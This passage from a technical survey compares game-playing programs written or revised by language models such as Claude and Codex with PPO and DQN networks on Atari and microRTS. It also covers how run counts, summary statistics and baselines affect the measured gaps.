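Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) used no neural teacher in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*. Their Python policies took OCAtari lists as input, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet revised the code up to 20 times per game based on recorded play. They compared the results with published DQN and PPO results from CleanRL, an open-source collection of deep reinforcement learning programs. The table gives scores, with training times in brackets.

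| Game | Program | DQN | PPO | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 (43 min) | 20 (10 h 6 min) | 19 (2 h 24 min) | 14.59 |
| Breakout | 353 (1 h 31 min) | 302 (26 h 54 min) | 443 (3 h 8 min) | 30.47 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 (36 min) | 1,383 (26 h 52 min) | 939 (5 h 39 min) | 1,668.67 |

The program outscores each network in two of the three games. Compared with the better network in each game, it scores one point higher in Pong, 90 points lower in Breakout and 183 points lower in Space Invaders.

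The finished Pong program calculates where the ball will reach the paddle. Suppose the ball is at x = 80 and y = 170, moving 4 pixels right and 3 pixels down per step, and the paddle is at x = 140. The ball needs 60/4 = 15 steps to get there, which would put it at y = 170 + 45 = 215. The lower wall is at y = 190, so the program reflects the path and aims for 2 × 190 − 215 = 165.

Kuang and colleagues supplied much of this plan themselves, while the networks received no such advice. They divided each policy into functions, such as one to predict the ball's path and another to move the paddle, and described in words what each should do. For Pong, they explained that the ball bounces and gave the positions of the walls. For Breakout, they listed the value of each row of bricks and explained the advantage of opening a vertical tunnel to the top.

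The language model also received hints that depended on the current score, such as to improve the paddle's positioning. In Pong, the program scored 7 when the feedback came from short stretches of play, and 21 when the model also received the full-game score and these hints. In one test, the description omitted the position of Breakout's right-hand wall, but the model inferred it from a bounce at x = 152.

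The program's advantage in training time depends partly on the baseline. CleanRL's networks trained with eight copies of the game in parallel. Kuang and colleagues note that an optimised setup with 32 copies can reach about 450 on Breakout in 33 minutes. The program took 91 minutes to reach 353. Its advantage in the amount of experience needed is clearer. It used twenty rounds, each with 300 steps of recorded play and a test of about 4,000 steps, for a total of roughly 86,000 steps.

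### Networks with the same object lists

Nie and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, ran a follow-up on eight games and gave the networks OCAtari's object lists too. The programs received the lists as Python dictionaries, while DQN and PPO received them as plain numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet again revised the programs, with five trials per game.

| Policy | Median human-normalised score | Median training time |
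|---|---|---|
| Program | 44.3% | 8.3 min |
| DQN | 71.5% | 291.6 min |
| PPO | 108.1% | 219.3 min |

PPO's median is more than twice the programs', but PPO took about 26 times as long to train. The ratios of the medians correspond to a g of about 0.59 against PPO and 0.38 against DQN. These values are approximate because each median may come from a different game. The programs narrowly beat PPO in two of the three earlier games, but not across this larger set.

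These networks were not especially strong. A master's student wrote the object-list versions in about three days, and training and debugging took another two weeks. The team took most settings from CleanRL and did not search systematically for better settings or a better architecture. More tuning would probably increase the networks' lead, but replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with a newer language model might reduce it.

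The model revised the programs either after every action or after a longer stretch of play, usually 100 steps or more. Longer stretches gave better results in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix, while updating after every action did better in Freeway, Enduro, Q\*bert and Seaquest. Choosing the better schedule for each game after seeing the results is a form of tuning and would raise the programs' scores.

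### Twenty episodes of Code to Control

Ahmed and colleagues gave their language model less help with strategy. For Atari they used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Their prompt gave general advice about control, such as anticipating where objects are going, but did not include the rules of the game or a demonstration. The controllers received OCAtari lists as input, and the model revised the controllers between episodes, with 20 episodes per run.

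The study covers Pong, Breakout, Freeway, Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. The programs outscored PPO trained for 100,000 steps on all six games. With 20 million steps, PPO overtook them on Pong, Breakout and Freeway but remained behind on the other three. The programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps on most games.

A program's score for a run is its best score in 20 episodes, and the reported figure is the median of three runs. Using the best episode rewards luck, which favours the program if PPO's scores are averages. In the median run, the best episode was the fifth of the 20. In 28 per cent of all episodes, the score was more than a quarter lower than in the previous episode.

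The Pong revision from the first section, which raised the score from −8 to +18, produced this rule (in simplified form):

```
predicted = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
if paddle.y < predicted - 4: move down
else if paddle.y > predicted + 4: move up
else: stay
```

Suppose the ball is at a height of 100 and moving down 3 pixels per tick, and the centre of the paddle is at 106. The old controller does nothing, because the paddle is within 8 pixels of its target of 100. The new one predicts a height of 115 and moves the paddle down at once. This version came after seven calls to the language model and 25,312 environment steps. Unlike Kuang and colleagues' program, it ignores bounces off the walls, which may be why it still lost a few points.

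### A perfect game of Breakout

In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng reports a Breakout program that scored 864. The game has two successive walls of bricks, each worth 432 points, so 864 is the highest possible score and a network can at best match it.

The coding agent Codex, working as it did on the MuJoCo tasks, first located the ball and the paddle by colour in the image, then searched the console's 128 bytes of memory for values that changed with their positions. An early version of its program scored 99. The next notable version returned the ball reliably but stopped at 387, because the ball kept following the same path without hitting any more bricks.

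Codex's solution was to hit the ball away from the centre of the paddle on purpose. If the score had not changed for 1,024 steps, the program shifted its target by 12 pixels to one side, then 12 to the other, then 6 to each side. This changed the angle of the ball and raised the score to 507. Adding a rule that aimed only three steps ahead for fast, low balls raised it to 839.

The last 25 points required more delicate changes. Near the end of the game, the deliberate shift sometimes pulled the paddle away from the ball, so Codex gradually reduced the shift over the ball's last eight steps before reaching the paddle. When the ball is two steps away, a shift of 12 pixels becomes 3. Codex also corrected for a one-step delay in the paddle's movement. The final version scored 864 in all three test episodes.

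Codex later replaced the memory readings with detectors that find the ball, paddle and bricks in the image. This version also reached 864, after 14,504 further steps. That count excludes Codex's earlier work discovering the strategy with the memory readings.

This result helps explain PPO's lead over Kuang and colleagues' Breakout program. Since Python can express a program that scores 864, the gap of 90 points splits into

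443 − 353 = (443 − 864) + (864 − 353) = −421 + 511

On this account, the search lost 511 points, and a program in the language could have outscored the network by 421. But Weng's program chose an action on every frame, while Kuang and colleagues' had to keep each action for four frames, which may lower the best possible score.

### Searches over all 57 games

Weng also ran Codex on all 57 games without guiding it during the runs. For each game, three runs used images and three used the console's memory, for a total of 342 runs. The instructions prohibited using neural networks or reading the game's source code. They also limited each run to 20 million frames and turned off frame skipping and sticky actions.

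The comparison networks were trained with two versions of PPO, one from OpenAI Baselines and one from CleanRL. The table gives median human-normalised scores over the 57 games.

| Result for programs | Programs | OpenAI Baselines PPO | CleanRL PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, about 10 million steps | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Memory, about 10 million steps | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Better of the two inputs for each game | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
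| Best single run for each game | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

With images as input and no selection, the programs finish slightly behind both versions of PPO. They beat one version when the better input, images or memory, is chosen for each game, and both when only the best of the six runs is counted. The second comparison favors the programs because the networks' best runs were not selected in the same way. Early in training, the programs led without any selection, with medians at 1 million steps of 0.32 from images and 0.26 from memory, both clearly above PPO's.

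The programs did worse with the console's memory, even though it contains the exact state of the game. Its bytes have no labels, so Codex had to discover which one held the position of the ball and which the number of lives. The ball may be easier to identify on the screen, where it is a bright square on a dark background.

The results differed greatly between games, which the medians don't show. The programs did relatively well on Asterix, James Bond, Centipede, Bowling, Skiing and Tennis. PPO was much stronger on Atlantis, Video Pinball, Up'n Down, Assault, Road Runner and Star Gunner. On Breakout, Boxing and a few others, both scored well above the human reference.

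Montezuma's Revenge requires a long series of precise moves before the first reward. One run scored 400 with a program that replays 86 short sequences of actions and hardly reacts to the game. That is a human-normalised score of only 0.09, based on the reference scores in *Turning Sand to Gold*. The result also depends on the absence of sticky actions, a setting in which the simulator randomly delays new actions. If each sequence begins with a new action and the simulator delays new actions 25 per cent of the time, the chance that all 85 changes between sequences happen on schedule is 0.75⁸⁵, or about one in 40 billion. Some delays would be harmless, but the program has no way to recover from the rest.

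### The strongest networks

The PPO and DQN baselines are far from the best neural methods on Atari. Agent57, from 2020, was the first system to beat the human reference on all 57 games. The programs' unselected median of 0.81 means they fell short of the human reference on at least 29 games. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, a later system, LBC, has a mean human-normalised score above 10,000 per cent, or more than 100 on the scale used here.

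A few games with very high scores inflate that mean. A stricter measure replaces the ordinary human reference with human world records and caps very high scores. On this measure, the median is 64.93 per cent for LBC and 43.62 per cent for Agent57. A fair comparison would score the programs the same way, and Breakout would be one of their best games.

The strongest networks generally need much more experience. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) compares recent methods on ten difficult games using 200 million frames per run, ten times the limit for Weng's programs. Its baselines include DreamerV3 and two improved versions of DQN, Rainbow and IQN. None of the program studies described here tested these three methods. The ranking among networks also depends on which part of training is averaged, since Rainbow and IQN swap places when the score covers all of training instead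 of the final tenth.

The programs have their clearest advantage over networks when training is limited. With enough training, the best networks are well ahead across the full set of games, although a few programs, such as the one for Breakout, cannot be beaten.

### What the language model may already know

PPO starts training on an Atari game with random weights, whereas a language model has probably already been trained on manuals, strategy guides and published code for the same game. The language model's count of environment steps doesn't include this earlier training.

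*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that such knowledge matters. Claude wrote the weights of small neural networks directly, without any trial runs, and the median network beat PPO at 100,000 steps on four of five tasks, including Breakout. These policies were networks, so readable code cannot explain their advantage over PPO. The result also shows that PPO at 100,000 steps, one of the baselines for Code to Control, is easy to beat.

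On LunarLander, Claude named the controller that comes with the public version of the task and translated it into weights. The networks chose the same action as that controller in 88 to 95 per cent of the situations they reached. This comparison was not possible for Breakout because the study had no reference controller for it.

The Atari studies differ in how much information they gave the model about the game. Weng's instructions named each game. Ahmed and colleagues described the task generically, but a list with a ball, a player and an opponent is easy to recognise as Pong. Their model's earlier program scored −8, and the successful revision responded to a fault in the recorded play, so the model did not simply recall a finished program. General knowledge of ball games may still have suggested the fix.

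Tests on modified games would show more clearly whether a language model is learning or remembering a solution. Ahmed and colleagues built suitable versions of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flaps through gaps between pipes. Their programs for the normal game still worked with stronger gravity or narrower gaps, but failed with gravity reversed, even after a search refitted their constants. A language model that relied on a remembered solution would presumably fail on the reversed game too, but the researchers did not test this by asking the model to write a new program for it.

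### Matching the observations

Three of the studies gave programs and networks the same kind of input, and their results differ. Trees distilled from PPO scored about as well as PPO on most games when both used object lists. PPO scored much higher than programs written by a language model, again with object lists for both. Weng's programs scored nearly as well as PPO when both used images.

The first two results suggest that object lists contain enough information for a good program, and that the language model often failed to find one. Having a teacher to imitate gives distillation a large advantage in this search, as it did in TORCS. The programs' scores are not directly comparable, though, because the two studies share only some games and Kohler and colleagues measured their trees against their own PPO networks.

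In the third result, Codex wrote its own object detectors, which shows that a program does not always need to be given the objects. Writing detectors is feasible in Atari because the graphics are simple and each object usually keeps the same colours. Weng doubts that code without a neural network could identify objects in ordinary photographs.

Even when a program and a network receive the same information, it may suit one better than the other. A Python program can loop over a list of missiles and apply one rule to each. The simple networks in Nie and colleagues' study received a fixed row of numbers, so they had to learn separately how to respond to the first missile, the second and so on. A network designed for lists of objects might do better.

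None of these studies reports scores for the same PPO network on both pixels and object lists, under the same budget and other settings. That comparison would show how much of the gap in Kuang and colleagues' experiments comes from the difference in observations. For example, if PPO reached 443 on Breakout sooner with object lists, the program would have a smaller advantage in training time but would still score 90 points lower.

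## microRTS: win rates between synthesised programs and trained networks

microRTS is a small open-source strategy game for two players. A policy's return depends on the opponent as well as the task, unlike in the racing, grid, locomotion and Atari tasks, so researchers report win rates. Synthesised programs and trained networks have played each other directly in this game, and map size has affected the results more than any other factor.

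### The game

A match takes place on a grid, usually between 8 × 8 and 64 × 64 squares. Each player starts with some combination of bases and workers. A base stores resources and trains more workers, who harvest resources, build structures and can also fight. A barracks trains three kinds of combat unit (light, heavy and ranged), which differ in strength and in how much damage they do. A player wins by destroying everything the opponent has.

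The players give orders to all their units at the same time. In the main track of the annual competition, both can see the whole map and the rules contain no randomness. According to the microRTS AI competition's *General Rules* (2025), each player has 100 milliseconds per game cycle to decide, and a match on a 16 × 16 map is a draw if it is undecided after 5,000 cycles.

The main strategic choice is when to attack. A player can rush, sending cheap units across the map immediately, or build an economy first and then a stronger army.

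### What a win rate measures

The usual formula counts a draw as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ · draws) / matches

If a draw counts as half a win, two wins, one draw and seven losses give a win rate of 25 per cent. Some studies leave draws out. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026), for example, divides wins by wins plus losses. With 40 wins, 40 draws and 20 losses, the win rate is 60 per cent if draws count as half and 67 per cent if they are left out.

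An average win rate also depends on who else is playing. Suppose three players always choose rock, paper and scissors. Each beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three have a win rate of 50 per cent. If a second rock player joins and a draw counts as half a win, paper rises to 67 per cent, rock stays at 50 and scissors drops to 33. Paper now has the highest win rate, although its strategy has not changed and it still loses to scissors.

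microRTS has similar cycles. Leenders and colleagues trained a network that follows simple commands, such as which kind of unit to build. Against COAC, a hand-written program that won the 2020 competition, the network won every decisive game when it built ranged units throughout. Against another program, ObiBotKenobi, switching from light to ranged units partway through reduced its wins from seven out of seven to one out of eight.

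### Choosing opponents for the search

A search for a good program has to test its candidates against opponents. Nobody knows the best opponent in advance, so researchers use self-play, in which the search produces programs for both sides and each new program has to beat earlier ones. *Choosing Well Your Opponents* (Moraes, Aleixo et al., 2023) compares four ways of choosing which earlier programs to use as opponents, with hill climbing as the search method each time.

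They explain the differences with a toy game in which rangers defend the gates of a park against poachers. The rangers win if they defend every gate that the poachers attack. With two gates, the best program defends both.

Iterated best response tests each candidate only against the latest opponent, which can trap the players in a cycle. In a game where rangers defend gates against poachers, if the rangers defend gate 2, the poachers learn to attack gate 1. The rangers then defend gate 1, the poachers switch to gate 2, and the rangers go back to defending gate 2. A single opponent also gives hill climbing little guidance, because most small changes to a losing program produce another losing program, and the results don't show which is closer to winning.

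Fictitious play keeps every earlier opponent. Once the rangers have to face both attacks, only a program that defends both gates can win every match. The drawback is that after 50 rounds, each candidate has to play 50 opponents.

Double oracle treats the programs found so far as a small game, works out the best mix of strategies for each side, and keeps only the opponents in that mix. This can discard useful opponents. In an example with five gates, the poachers have one program that attacks gates 1, 2 and 3 and another that attacks gates 1, 2 and 5. The second beats every ranger program found so far, so double oracle drops the first, and the next ranger program gains nothing by defending gate 3.

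Moraes and colleagues' own method, 2L (Local Learner), drops an opponent only if the others make it redundant. During each search, it records which opponents beat which candidates. It then looks for a small set of opponents that still beats every candidate the full set could beat. For example, if one ranger program defends gates 1 and 2 and another defends only gate 2, the first program stops every attack the second would, so 2L drops the second program. If a dropped opponent later beats the new program, 2L brings it back and repeats the search.

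### 2L against the hand-written winners

Moraes and colleagues tested the resulting programs against COAC and Mayari, the hand-written programs that won the 2020 and 2021 competitions. They ran each method eight times, used a tournament between the eight programs to choose the best, and repeated this procedure five times. The chosen programs played ten matches per map against each opponent. The table gives average win rates over seven maps from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32.

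| Method | Against COAC | Against Mayari |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | 48% | 49% |
| Fictitious play | 63% | 64% |
| Double oracle | 70% | 55% |
| 2L | 76% | 66% |

All four methods searched the same language, so programs written in it can beat COAC in at least 76 per cent of matches on average. Iterated best response's search therefore missed better programs, which lowered its win rate against COAC by at least 28 percentage points. Moraes and colleagues report only averages over the seven maps, so 2L may have lost to COAC or Mayari on some of them.

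### RAISocketAI

*A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes RAISocketAI, a PPO-trained network that is the strongest in these comparisons. An earlier PPO network, described in *Gym-μRTS* (2021), had reached a 91 per cent win rate against a range of bots, but only on one 16 × 16 map. Its hardest opponent, Droplet, usually destroyed its first barracks. This had rarely happened in training, and the network kept trying to rebuild until it ran out of resources.

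RAISocketAI first trained for 300 million steps by playing against itself and its earlier versions. It initially earned rewards for intermediate achievements such as producing combat units, and later almost entirely for winning. After this training, it beat most bots but won only 20 per cent of its games against COAC. Goodfriend therefore trained it further against COAC and Mayari until it beat each about 90 per cent of the time, then trained copies for three individual maps. The finished system contains seven networks and selects one for each match according to the map and the speed of the computer. Training took 70 GPU-days, 19 of them for the network that plays the largest maps.

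In the 2023 competition, RAISocketAI played both 2L and Mayari, which the organisers had entered as reference opponents. The last column comes from Goodfriend's own tests on a desktop computer.

| Map | Against 2L, competition | Against Mayari, competition | Against Mayari, own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| basesWorkers 8 × 8 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| FourBasesWorkers 8 × 8 | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| NoWhereToRun 9 × 8 | 70% | 70% | 99% |
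| basesWorkers 16 × 16 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| TwoBasesBarracks 16 × 16 | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| DoubleGame 24 × 24 | 80% | 75% | 100% |
| BWDistantResources 32 × 32 | 3% | 35% | 99% |
| BloodBath 64 × 64 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 60% | 65% | 87% |

The network beat 2L on all six maps up to 24 × 24, with an average win rate of 79 per cent to 2L's 21. It lost almost every match on the two largest maps, where its win rate was 97 percentage points lower than 2L's. 2L is a better test of the network than Mayari, because the network had trained against Mayari.

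### Slow computers

The competition's computers had no graphics processors, and some were apparently slow. When RAISocketAI took longer than 100 milliseconds to compute its orders, it skipped its turn. The organisers ran each map's matches in several batches. On the 8 × 8 basesWorkers map, RAISocketAI won 98 to 100 per cent of its games in three batches but only 5 and 28 per cent in the other two. Without such outliers, its average win rate over the eight maps rises from 74 to 84 per cent.

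The time limit probably also explains the poor results on the 32 × 32 map. Before each match on that map, RAISocketAI timed its main network and switched to a smaller one if the main network was too slow. In Goodfriend's tests against Mayari, the main network won 99 per cent of games and the smaller network won 58 per cent.

RAISocketAI's overall win rate in the competition was 72 per cent, lower than 2L's 76 and Mayari's 82, even though it beat both in direct play. It failed to win some games against weak opponents, possibly because it skipped turns. As player 1, it won only 87 per cent of its games against a bot that moves mostly at random, while Mayari won all of its games against it.

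### Why the largest map is hard

RAISocketAI also lost every game on BloodBath in Goodfriend's own tests, except against the simplest worker rush, so a faster computer would not have helped there. Games on that map averaged 3,500 steps for a later version of the network, compared with about 925 on the 32 × 32 map, so the network has to connect a win with decisions made thousands of steps earlier. According to Goodfriend, rushing works well on every map except BloodBath, where building up an army first works better.

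A hand-written program, Mayari, proved useful for training networks. Goodfriend trained new networks to copy Mayari's actions, whereas in this literature the program usually imitates a network. The training took 23 GPU-days. On BloodBath, the copy beat Mayari in 40 per cent of games and COAC in 20 per cent. Another 49 GPU-days of PPO raised its average win rate over all maps from 71 to 88 per cent, but its win rate on BloodBath fell to 5 per cent against Mayari and 0 per cent against COAC.

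### LISS against RAISocketAI

Moraes and Lelis (2024), in *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces*, compared synthesised programs with RAISocketAI on six maps. Their method, LISS, aims to reduce wasted testing in hill climbing. When they randomly changed microRTS programs, about 19 per cent of the new versions behaved exactly like the original, so testing them gave no new information.

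LISS first runs 2L on one training map and cuts every program found in that search into fragments. It runs each fragment in 400 game situations, records the orders it produces, and keeps one fragment for each distinct pattern of orders. On a new map, it usually changes a program by inserting one of these fragments instead of random code. Only about 1 per cent of changes that used a fragment left the program's behaviour unchanged.

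For each map, Moraes and Lelis ran LISS six times and kept the winner of a tournament among the six resulting programs. They did this five times, and the win rates below are averages over the five winners. G is the network's win rate minus the program's, in percentage points.

| Map | LISS against COAC | LISS against Mayari | LISS against RAISocketAI | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoWhereToRun 9 × 8 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 40.8% | +18 |
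| itsNotSafe 15 × 14 | 100.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% | −100 |
| letMeOut 16 × 8 | 72.5% | 88.3% | 60.0% | −20 |
| Barricades 24 × 24 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 97.5% | −95 |
| Chambers 32 × 32 | 37.5% | 47.5% | 100.0% | −100 |
| BloodBath 64 × 64 | 67.5% | 90.0% | 100.0% | −100 |
| Average | 62.9% | 73.9% | 83.1% | −66 |

The paper's supplement swaps the letMeOut results for Mayari and RAISocketAI, which would make the gap −77. The number of matches is also uncertain. Five programs playing ten matches each would give 50, but a win rate of 40.83 per cent is impossible with 50 matches and possible with 60.

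### Specialised programs, unprepared networks

The average gap of −66 points is weak evidence about programs and networks in general, because RAISocketAI was at its weakest on most of these maps. For Barricades and Chambers, it has only a general network for maps up to 32 × 32. Goodfriend describes this network and the one for 64 × 64 maps as last resorts, since they won about 40 per cent of their games and never beat COAC or Mayari. On BloodBath, LISS won every match against RAISocketAI, but so did LightRush, a simple hand-written bot from 2017, in Goodfriend's tests.

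RAISocketAI had not trained on itsNotSafe or letMeOut. On itsNotSafe, the very simple strategy of training a ranged unit and attacking is strong. LISS finds this strategy easily because it searches on that map, while its opponents use strategies developed for other maps.

RAISocketAI has a specialised network of its main design for only one of the six maps, NoWhereToRun, and the network won there. RAISocketAI also beat 2L on this map in the competition, with 70 per cent of the points. On BloodBath, it lost every match to both kinds of synthesised program. The two comparisons therefore agree on the two maps they share, and their averages are opposite because their other maps differ.

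COAC beat LISS on Barricades and Chambers, even though Moraes and Lelis had made programs specifically for those maps and COAC was not written for them.

The competition includes maps that entrants have not seen, and the 2025 rules give each agent one hour to prepare for a new map. RAISocketAI's quickest training for a single map took 3.6 GPU-days. LISS allows up to 400 seconds for each new program in self-play, so an hour would be enough for nine. Nobody has reported how strong its programs would be after an hour.

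### Commands that contain tactics

The programs also have an easier set of actions to choose from. Both 2L and LISS use the Microlanguage, a DSL designed for microRTS. This is a simplified version of a program that LISS found for BloodBath, without most of its rules for moving combat units:

```
for each unit:
    harvest(1)
    build(Barracks, EnemyDir, 1)
    harvest(9)
    train(Heavy, Right, 50)
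    train(Worker, EnemyDir, 4)
    attack(Closest)
```

A unit keeps the first order it receives, so earlier lines take priority. One worker starts harvesting, another builds a barracks when there are enough resources, and the remaining workers harvest. The base trains up to four workers, and the barracks trains heavy units, which attack the nearest enemy.

Each command in the programs' language stands for a long series of actions. A worker told to harvest walks to a resource, picks some up, carries it back to the base and starts again. The network has to learn this behaviour from single steps, selecting in every cycle whether each unit moves, harvests, returns resources, produces or attacks, and in which direction. The language's conditions can also contain tactical knowledge, such as a check for whether the opponent has a unit that could kill one of the player's units with a single attack.

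This help probably matters most on large maps. Goodfriend suggests that networks trained on small maps fail to extend skills such as gathering resources and pursuing enemies to longer distances. A program can use the same command, `attack(Closest)`, at any distance.

In close combat, the same commands are a limitation. Moraes and Lelis attribute their loss on NoWhereToRun to the Microlanguage, which can express broad decisions such as what to build but not the fine control of individual units that the network learned. If they are right, this part of the gap comes from the language rather than the search. Hand-written programs such as COAC and Mayari avoid the restriction because their programmers used ordinary Java.

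Neither comparison included a network that chooses among the Microlanguage's commands. Including one would show how much of the programs' lead on large maps comes from the commands.

### Fragments from a language model

LISS needs a complete run on another map to build its library of fragments. *InnateCoder* (Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues, 2025) takes its fragments from programs that a language model writes before any match, given a description of the game and the grammar of the Microlanguage. These programs rarely play well as a whole, but parts of them can be useful. For example, a program that attacks badly may still contain a good rule for training workers.

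InnateCoder cuts the programs into fragments and filters out those that behave alike, much as LISS does. It then searches by hill climbing, taking 60 per cent of its changes from the fragments and generating the rest at random from the grammar. It found strong programs in fewer games than the same search without fragments or with fragments learned from play. The method is cheap because it needs the language model only at the start.

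In Karel, LLM-GS started hill climbing from the best complete program its language model wrote. InnateCoder can instead use good ideas from many poor programs, which suits microRTS because a complete first attempt is likely to lose.

### Who has won the competition

The microRTS AI competition has run every year since 2017 except 2022. The table omits 2018, 2019 and 2025.

| Year | Winner | Type |
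|---|---|---|
| 2017 | LightRush | hand-written program |
| 2020 | COAC | hand-written program |
| 2021 | Mayari | hand-written program |
| 2023 | RAISocketAI | neural networks |
| 2024 | TMA | apparently a hand-written program |

RAISocketAI was the first network to win the competition, so the winners of 2018 and 2019 were not networks. No synthesised program appears in the table. In 2023, 2L had a higher win rate than the winner, but it was a reference opponent and so was not eligible to win.

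The 2025 competition used ten public maps, all 16 × 16, which should favour networks because they have done well at this size. Leenders and colleagues trained two new PPO agents, each in a single run on three maps, and tested them against twelve opponents on one of the ten competition maps. Both agents won at least 95 per cent of their decisive games against COAC, Mayari and TMA, which they had trained against. Against RAISocketAI, which was not among their training opponents, one won 1 per cent of its decisive games and the other 34 per cent. The test included no program from 2L, LISS or InnateCoder.

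IEEE CoG has hosted the microRTS competition in recent years, but its 2026 *Competitions* list does not include it. A separate MicroRTS LLM Competition, held at another conference in 2026, tests language-model agents against six reference opponents, including COAC, on 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 maps. Its *Competition Rules* allow 15 minutes per game and admit rule-based agents for comparison. *How to Submit Your Agent* explains that agents can also use ready-made commands for harvesting, building, training and attacking, which is one of the advantages that the Microlanguage gives synthesised programs.

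## How seeds, budgets and teachers change the measured gap

In microRTS, the choice of maps could change whether the network or the programs led. On a single task, the number of runs, the budget and the choice of teacher can affect the comparison just as much.

### Three runs of an unreliable network

On the TORCS track Aalborg, DDPG crashed in 10 of 25 runs. Suppose its true crash rate is 40 per cent and a researcher trains only three networks. All three finish with probability 0.6³ = 0.22, so about one researcher in five would see no crashes at all. The median of the three is a crash if at least two of them crash, which has a probability of

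3 · 0.4² · 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.35

If two laboratories each ran this experiment, they would have a 46 per cent chance of disagreeing about whether the median network finishes. With 25 runs each, the probability that the median network crashes falls to 15 per cent, and the chance of disagreement falls to 26 per cent.

The crash rate is uncertain even after 25 runs. For 10 crashes in 25, the Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is 23 to 59 per cent. PROPEL's PID programs crashed in 3 of 25 runs on the same track. If both methods had the same true crash rate, a difference this large would occur about 5 per cent of the time. The Aalborg results alone are therefore only moderate evidence that the programs are more reliable, although the programs also crashed less often on the other four tracks.

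### Mean, median and best

Suppose a network scores 100 when its training succeeds and 0 when it fails, and training fails 40 per cent of the time. A program scores 80 in every run. With many runs of each, the gap depends on how the researcher summarises them:

| Summary | Network | Program | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 80 | −20 |
| Interquartile mean | 70 | 80 | −10 |
| Median | 100 | 80 | +20 |
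| Best run | 100 | 80 | +20 |

The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. If only 25 per cent of the runs failed, it would exclude every failure.

The mean return and the failure rate matter most to someone who plans to train once, while the best run matters more to someone who can train many times, as long as they count all the runs in the training budget.

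The best run is misleading, however, when the scores are noisy. Suppose several policies are equally good, and their measured scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of three scores will be 8.5 points above the true mean, and the highest of 20 will be 18.7 points above it. A program scored on its best episode out of 20, as in one of the Atari studies, could therefore look almost 19 points better than an equally good network scored on its average. Rerunning the chosen policy on new episodes removes this advantage.

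This problem has affected comparisons between networks too. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five neural methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps per game. One of them, CURL, had appeared to beat another, DER, but CURL's published scores used the maximum of several evaluations. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL.

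### How many runs a gap needs

A standard formula gives the number of runs each method needs:

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 · (σ/Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the gap the researcher wants to detect. The constants give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of size Δ, and a 5 per cent chance of finding a gap when there is none. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in the later stages of model training, gives an example with a standard deviation of 0.05. Detecting a gap of 0.05 takes 16 runs per method, a gap of 0.03 takes 44 and a gap of 0.02 takes 99.

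By the same formula, some of the MuJoCo comparisons used too few runs to establish which method scores higher. On Ant, over three runs per method, Qiu and Zhu's π-PRL program scored 106 points less than their SAC network. Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, list a standard deviation of 844 for that program, apparently between runs. If the network's scores vary as much, detecting a gap of 106 points would take about 1,000 runs per method.

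Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread reliably, so a small standard deviation may be due to chance. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained each of its baselines with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 90 per cent of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, though, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20, because the first few runs happened to agree.

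Scores over many games also need large samples. Using median scores on 26 Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues needed about 25 runs to establish a 25 per cent improvement and 100 runs for a 10 per cent improvement. They recommend reporting an interval instead of a single number and calculating it with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing runs, with replacement, and records how much the result varies. To summarise many tasks, they prefer the interquartile mean to the median because it varies less between experiments. They also recommend performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that exceed each possible score. In the example above, a profile would show that 40 per cent of the networks failed.

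The more recent *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends the bootstrap, and warns against testing many pairs of methods without a correction. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, twenty comparisons between equally good methods would produce one false alarm on average. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) runs each method with the same 50 seeds, pairs the runs that share a seed, and analyses the 50 differences between them. This can cancel out some of the luck that paired runs share.

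### 4,000 trials with weak networks

Running more trials makes an estimate more precise but doesn't correct for a weak baseline. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt a 1991 artificial-life experiment and ran 4,000 trials per method. A population of agents lives on a 100 × 100 grid, where they eat plants, hide in trees from carnivores and reproduce. A trial ends when the last agent dies or after 2,000 steps. The table gives the average trial length in steps.

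| Policy | Learning and evolution | Learning only | Evolution only | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1,277 | 1,149 | 1,013 | – |
| Network | 1,075 | 1,015 | 837 | 905 |

With both learning and evolution, the populations with programs survived 202 steps longer than those with networks, with a 95 per cent interval of 180 to 223. The true difference is probably larger, because 902 of the program trials and 479 of the network trials were still running at the 2,000-step limit.

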